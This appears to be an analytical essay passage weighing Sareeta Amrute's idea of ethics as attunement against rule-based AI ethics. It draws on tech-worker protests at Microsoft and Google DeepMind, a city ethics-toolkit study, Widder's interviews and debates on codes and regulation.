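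Amrute expects people with histories of migration and racism to react to things their colleagues overlook, and they may well do so. But the same histories often leave them with the most to lose by speaking, which is a serious difficulty for her argument. A programmer on a temporary visa, like those she met in Berlin, may recognise a problem before anyone else does and still be the last to report it. If protests depend on such people, they also depend on colleagues with secure jobs willing to take the risk for them.

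### Campaigns in a weaker labour market

Bargaining power has since shifted further towards employers. In *TC or GTFO*, a newsletter essay about anonymous forums for tech workers, theparticipantobserver reports that companies cut more than 245,000 tech jobs in 2025 and an estimated 150,000 in the first part of 2026. An engineer's threat to leave carries weight because replacing her is slow and expensive, but it carries less when AI can write much of her code. A data analyst told Sum and colleagues that complex work had given way to labelling data for systems meant to automate the job. Hundreds of people in India who had been labelling data for the same project lost their jobs once the company considered the AI sufficiently trained.

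Campaigns can still win some concessions. Microsoft employees had long protested against the company's business with the Israeli military. In August 2025, the *Guardian* and its partners reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. In September, Microsoft cut the unit off from some of its services. By then it had fired several of the protesters, and it kept other contracts with the Israeli military. The employees had kept drawing attention to the issue, but Microsoft didn't act until journalists provided evidence.

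Google's case is closer to 2018 because the customer was again the Pentagon. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reported that on 1 May 2026 the US government named Google among eight companies with agreements to provide AI for classified military networks. According to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* ("I feel ashamed of my work"), an account of BBC interviews by 王 (2026), the Pentagon may use Google's models for any lawful government purpose, but not for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control.

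Alex Turner, a researcher at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, tried to prevent the deal. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* describes how Turner sought the support of Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and proposed a framework that nobody evaluated. Senior managers insisted that Google would not give in, and then the company quietly signed. Turner had roughly followed Kerry's advice to bring a solution as well as a complaint and to find an influential ally. That method can fix a product, but it gives an employee no way to stop a contract that the leadership wants.

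It is hard to say why the employees succeeded in 2018 and failed in 2026. Google's researchers were presumably still among the hardest tech workers to replace. But seven other companies had reached similar agreements, and the US defence secretary had made AI in the armed forces a priority, so refusing would have done Google more harm. Google had also dropped its pledge on weapons by then, so its staff had fewer company commitments to cite. Its remaining principles mention human oversight and international law, and Google says it follows them when reviewing such contracts.

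A Google director resigned over the contracts in June, according to Collins (2026), in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*. In October Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher at DeepMind, quit and told the BBC that Google seemed to have no power to veto how the Pentagon used its AI. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned the same month after three years at the company. She objected to current military contracts rather than acting on speculative fears of an AI apocalypse, according to Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*.

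Liguori said that she had felt ashamed to work at Google as it pushed its AI further into military operations. She said that colleagues feared retaliation and felt watched, and that her contract forbade her to criticise Google for life. Google replied that staff have safe channels for raising concerns and that its policies prohibit retaliation. Her shame led to a public act, much as Amrute hoped, but Google kept the military contract and lost an employee who would probably have objected to the next one.

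## Whether attunement can replace rules in AI ethics

When Google's employees objected to the Pentagon contract in 2026, the company had already dropped the written pledge on weapons that they might have held it to. People who notice a problem may still need a rule to point to, so it matters how far attunement could replace rules.

The numbered steps below are a rough reconstruction of Amrute's argument from her abstract, blog post, keynote and podcast interview. She may order the ideas differently in the article.

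1. Digital technologies do some harm in use that nobody could have foreseen.
2. The people who write ethical rules cannot see some of this harm from where they stand.
3. People who stand elsewhere may notice it sooner.
4. People can train themselves to notice.
5. So an ethics for technology should train them to.

Amrute's own words support most of this. Her blog post supports the claim about unforeseen harm, and her abstract supports the claim that workers can train themselves. She told The Good Robot that feminist thought keeps her asking whose perspective is missing from a room, and that she has advocated "thinking of ethics as a kind of form of attunement". The claim that people in other positions notice sooner has the least support, since it depends mainly on her keynote remarks about bodies that do not fit.

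Amrute's argument doesn't imply that attunement should replace rules. That conclusion would also require rules to be of no further use once people are well attuned, which she doesn't believe. She said on the podcast that "we can't do without" policy frameworks.

### Unforeseen harm and distant rule-makers

On The Good Robot, Amrute gave a good example of harm that appeared only in use. During the Indian farmers' protests, activists in Vancouver and India wrote a campaign guide in a shared Google document, and the climate activist Greta Thunberg tweeted a link to it. By Amrute's account, the document exposed the IP addresses of people in India, and Google shared this information with the Indian government, which had the activists arrested. She points out that the default settings of such tools favour sharing. The people who chose those defaults were probably thinking of colleagues editing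 a report.

But people could have imagined the danger, and a rule could have reduced it, for instance by limiting what a company may hand over to a government. Many harms repeat earlier ones. Amrute discusses software that screens job applications by comparing them with the records of past employees, and so repeats past discrimination. She thinks companies should stop using it for now. Her recommendation is itself a rule, and a sensible one, because it doesn't depend on every recruiter sensing the problem for themselves.

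The best reply is that somebody had to notice the discrimination before anyone could propose a ban, and that new cases will keep coming. The philosopher Alpsancar (2023), in *What is AI Ethics?*, observes that the same scoring algorithm can be used for advertising, lending or personnel management, and its developers may not know which. Attunement is therefore most useful while a harm is new, and rules are most useful once people understand it.

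There is also some evidence that the people who write ethics codes have blind spots. Alpsancar summarises a 2019 study in which Greene, Hoffmann and Stark analysed several prominent statements of AI ethics. They found that the statements treat AI's effects as a concern of all humanity but give experts the job of dealing with them. The statements also present AI as inevitable, so that the only choice is whether to build it well or badly. Someone who thinks a particular system should not exist will find little in them to cite.

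A defender of codes can answer that this is a reason to invite more people to write them. That would help, but the new writers could only raise harms they had already noticed, so the code would still need people to keep noticing new ones.

### When feelings mislead

Alpsancar warns that when a code's principles are too abstract to settle a case, engineers may decide by gut feeling. An ethics that starts from feeling seems to invite this. A recruiter may feel uneasy about an applicant with an unfamiliar name and struggle to tell that prejudice from insight. Training might not help, because people also learn prejudices at work and in their neighbourhoods.

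Amrute's best defence would be to treat a feeling as a reason to investigate. A recruiter who looked into her unease might find that it had no basis. But to correct herself, she needs some standard, such as the idea that nobody should be refused a job because of their name. Attunement therefore seems to require at least a few principles for telling good feelings from bad ones.

Attunement also leaves open what to do. Suppose an engineer realises that a spam filter freezes the accounts of people like Munawar, who was writing one of her first emails. If he loosens the filter, more fraud will get through, and some of its victims will also be new to email. His sensitivity to people like Munawar doesn't settle how he should weigh their interests against those of the fraud victims. Amrute would probably advise him to talk to both groups, which is good advice, but someone would still have to set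 the filter's threshold.

### An ethics toolkit in a European city

Rattay and colleagues studied a team working for a large European city, which had tried to train something like attunement. The city had published a manifesto on the responsible use of data, written with citizens and businesses, and its in-house ethics experts turned the manifesto into a workshop. In the workshop, a team first states what its project is for and whom it serves, then connects the project to the manifesto's values. It scores itself on each value, lists the risks that go with low scores, and chooses ways to reduce them. One member becomes the "Ethics Owner", who keeps the process going afterwards.

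From autumn 2023, the first author spent five weeks working in person with two technical teams and joined their meetings online before and after. The researchers held 13 formal interviews and attended 45 meetings. They report mainly on one five-person team, which had kept using the toolkit and was developing a route planner for people with mobility impairments.

The team did learn to notice problems. After building a computer-vision model to measure how much of a pavement a wheelchair user could use, it realised that the city could use the same model to fine people for misplaced flowerpots and badly parked bikes, without making any pavement easier to pass. Paul, an AI specialist, wondered, "should we even do this?" Eli, a junior analyst, began to see blocked pavements around the city and moved bikes out of the way when she could. Nadine, a data scientist, worried that a good route planner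 might relieve other departments of the pressure to fix the streets.

These are examples of what Amrute hopes for, and the people involved reached them through workshops built on a list of principles, so it is hard to treat principles and attunement as rivals. The team members were also thinking mostly about harm to others, whereas the programmers Amrute met in Berlin complained mostly about their own treatment.

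They could do much less about what they noticed. They had no authority over pavements. Senior managers wanted an in-house version of ChatGPT, while the workshops encouraged the team to ask why anyone needed it. Johan, the project manager, described ideas that could meet every regulation even though "your gut feeling says that it's not a great idea". He said a manager would ultimately have to sign off on them. Nadine, as Ethics Owner, rewrote the workshop's ideas as tasks small enough for the team's three-week work plans, because otherwise nobody would have carried them out. She took the role seriously but disliked its name, saying "It feels heavy."

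Rattay and colleagues call the result moral stress. A kind and open team absorbed some of it, but the rest had "nowhere to go" because the wider organisation had no way of dealing with it. Team members kept asking the researchers what they were doing wrong. Rattay and colleagues think the team was doing nothing wrong, and that such discomfort is a normal part of taking ethics seriously. They recommend that teams hold debriefing sessions and that senior managers recognise ethics as emotional work.

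This is one team in one city, and nobody measured its stress before the toolkit was introduced. The rush of interest in AI after ChatGPT may have caused some of the strain. But the case is still worrying for Amrute's argument because conditions were unusually good: the team had time, supportive colleagues and an employer that wanted them to speak up. A content moderator working to a quota would have none of these. Debriefing would also do little about the cause of the strain, which was partly that the team could see more problems than it could act on.

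### Whose evidence counts

Workers who do speak up also need colleagues to believe them. For *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, Widder (2024) interviewed 75 technologists, 57 of them men, between early 2021 and late 2023. Most worked for companies, and others were open-source contributors, academics or activists. Many treated ethics as a chore, part of the paperwork required to release a system. One machine learning engineer, the only woman on her team, worked out the release steps for one product and then had to do them for every later one.

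Widder found that ethics work gained some legitimacy when people presented it as quantitative, or even automated it. A typical example is the model card, a standard summary of an AI model's purpose and performance, which practitioners compare to a food nutrition label. People who raised concerns from lived experience tended to be dismissed. Widder explains the difference partly through Diana Forsythe's finding that AI researchers count building systems as real work and leave out the social knowledge around it. He also draws on Sara Ahmed, who found that universities recognised harassment complaints only when the evidence "took the right form".

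If this is right, a firm could train its staff in attunement and then ignore what they noticed because they expressed it as a feeling. But some of the preference for numbers is reasonable. Widder discusses Gender Shades, in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru measured how the performance of facial recognition differed by gender and skin type. The study later came up in testimony to the US Congress. No individual's story could have established the size of those differences. Widder's interviews also cannot show how a manager would respond to the same concern expressed as a feeling and as a number, so we cannot use them to separate prejudice against experience from a fair demand for evidence.

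Widder proposes keeping quantitative methods but making clear what they cannot measure, an approach he calls "humble technical practices". A model card might include, for instance, a note that its authors never spoke to anyone the model had misjudged. An engineer who knew such a person would then have an official place to add what she knew.

### The case for rules

Rules give people outside a company something to enforce. Alpsancar, following the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, compares the power of law with that of technology. In a democracy, citizens help make the law through their representatives, can disobey it, and can contest it in court. Users of a technology must usually follow its built-in rules, with no say in making them and no court to appeal to. Better-attuned engineers might write kinder rules, but users would still depend on the engineers' goodwill.

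Voluntary codes have the same weakness, since nobody can sue a company for breaking its own code of ethics. Their record is also poor. *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics* (van Maanen, 2022) mentions a controlled study in which ethical guidelines had no effect on the behaviour of software engineers. Showing that training in attunement would do better would take a separate trial.

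Defenders of principles can reasonably answer this record by pointing to medicine, which also relies on a short list of principles and where they have some influence. Alpsancar cites Brent Mittelstadt's explanation that doctors share an aim and a professional identity, and work under strict regulation. On this view, AI codes failed because they lacked such institutions, and the remedy is to build them. Principles can help because legislators can turn them into law. The European Union's AI Act, only a proposal when Alpsancar wrote, is now in force, and regulators can fine companies that break it. Legislators could not write a law requiring engineers to be attuned, but they could require companies to look for harm after release and to protect employees who report it.

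Rules can also protect the workers Amrute cares about most. A moderator who tells her manager that something feels wrong risks her credibility and perhaps her job. If she can cite a legal duty, the company has to answer for the problem. An ethics of attunement may instead give the most work to the people with the least power, because they are expected to notice problems. Amrute could reply that she wants firms to count these workers among the designers, which would give them authority as well as responsibility. But a firm can easily accept their extra vigilance without giving them authority, much as Nadine became the owner of her team's ethics but gained no say over the city's plans.

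### Questions, cases and principles

Other critics of principles want to replace them with something more definite than feeling. Van Maanen proposes an ethics based on questions. Three come from the political philosopher Raymond Geuss: who does what to whom and for whose benefit, when the right moment to act is, and what makes an action seem legitimate in a given setting. Van Maanen adds a fourth, about whom to work with. These resemble the questions Amrute wants workers to keep asking about who decides and who may dissent, but van Maanen puts more weight on studying the situation before judging it. If the city's engineers had asked, before building their pavement model, who might use it on whom, they might have thought of the fines.

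Van Maanen is also more doubtful about what individuals can achieve. If a critic persuaded Amazon to make its smart speakers less harmful to the environment, Google or another company would take its place. When Google gave up Project Maven, the Pentagon likewise found other contractors. Neither a worker's trained sensitivity nor a company's code of ethics can solve that problem, but a law that binds every competitor might.

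Van Maanen explains why ethics should begin with practice by retelling a story from Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin, who served on an American national commission on medical and behavioural research in the 1970s. Its members came from very different backgrounds, yet they usually agreed about particular cases and started to disagree when they turned to general moral reasoning. Jonsen and Toulmin concluded that ethics should revive casuistry, the old practice of reasoning from one case to similar ones.

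The same commission's later work favours principles. In 1979 it published the Belmont Report, which sets out three of them (respect for persons, beneficence and justice), and American research ethics boards still use it. The commissioners' agreement on cases was valuable, but later boards had not been part of their discussions and needed something in writing.

The legal scholar Siapka (2025), in *Towards a Feminist Metaethics of AI*, asks how people should do AI ethics. Traditional metaethics describes what moral judgements are without recommending any. Siapka's feminist version also evaluates AI ethics as a field, examining whether ethicists' theories match their conduct, what damage ethical talk can do, who counts as an expert, and which topics and methods the field should include. Siapka wants ethicists to listen to the testimony of people affected by AI and to consider their feelings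 and their dependence on one another.

Amrute's article fits well into this programme, and she answers the question of expertise by saying that digital workers have some. But Siapka also warns against "ethics as branding", the use of ethics to appease critics and sell products. Attunement is as vulnerable to this as any code of ethics. A company could run and advertise workshops on noticing without changing any of its products, and outsiders would find this harder to expose than a broken promise.

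Amrute's work suggests that she sees rules and attunement as complements. The author note to her post *What Would A Techno-Ethics Look Like?* describes her as "developing ethical principles for technologists", and she offers three in the post. On The Good Robot, she explained why it mattered that Twitter users could finally choose caste when they reported abuse. Twitter could then count the reports of hatred against Dalits, people whom the caste system oppresses, and the numbers might justify a stronger policy. Activists had noticed the problem first, but the rule and the menu let a company notice it too.

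Rules and attunement can still get in each other's way. Van Maanen quotes a warning by the technology researcher Jacob Metcalf that administering an ethics code can take up the attention that the original problem deserved. An engineer who has filled in a long questionnaire may reasonably feel that she has done enough about ethics. The city's workshop avoided some of this by making the team discuss each new project, but a commercial firm might not allow time for that.

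### Who has taken up the article

Amrute's article has had a modest reception, with 41 citations listed by the index Scinapse in December 2025, six years after it appeared. Its most substantial known use is in human-computer interaction, the study of how people design and use computers, where Su and colleagues took up its claim about tech workers' histories. A study of laid-off tech workers by So and colleagues also cites it. Rattay and colleagues do not cite it, although their subject is very close to Amrute's and they cite Su and colleagues.

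The article has also reached feminist studies of AI. Chapter 11 of *Feminist AI* (2023) takes its title from it. The book has 21 chapters and, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, came out of a Cambridge project on gender and technology. Two of its four editors also host The Good Robot, so some of the attention comes from the same group of people. In reviews of the book, Johnson (2025) mentions the chapter once, as work on AI and labour, and Harrison does not mention it. In African studies, Thiel lists the article among the references to *Techno-Ethics and Feminist AI*, a post introducing a series on feminist AI in Africa. Thiel uses the term "techno-ethics" but does not discuss Amrute's argument.

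None of these writers criticises the article, and no direct critique of it is known, though one may exist among the other citing works.
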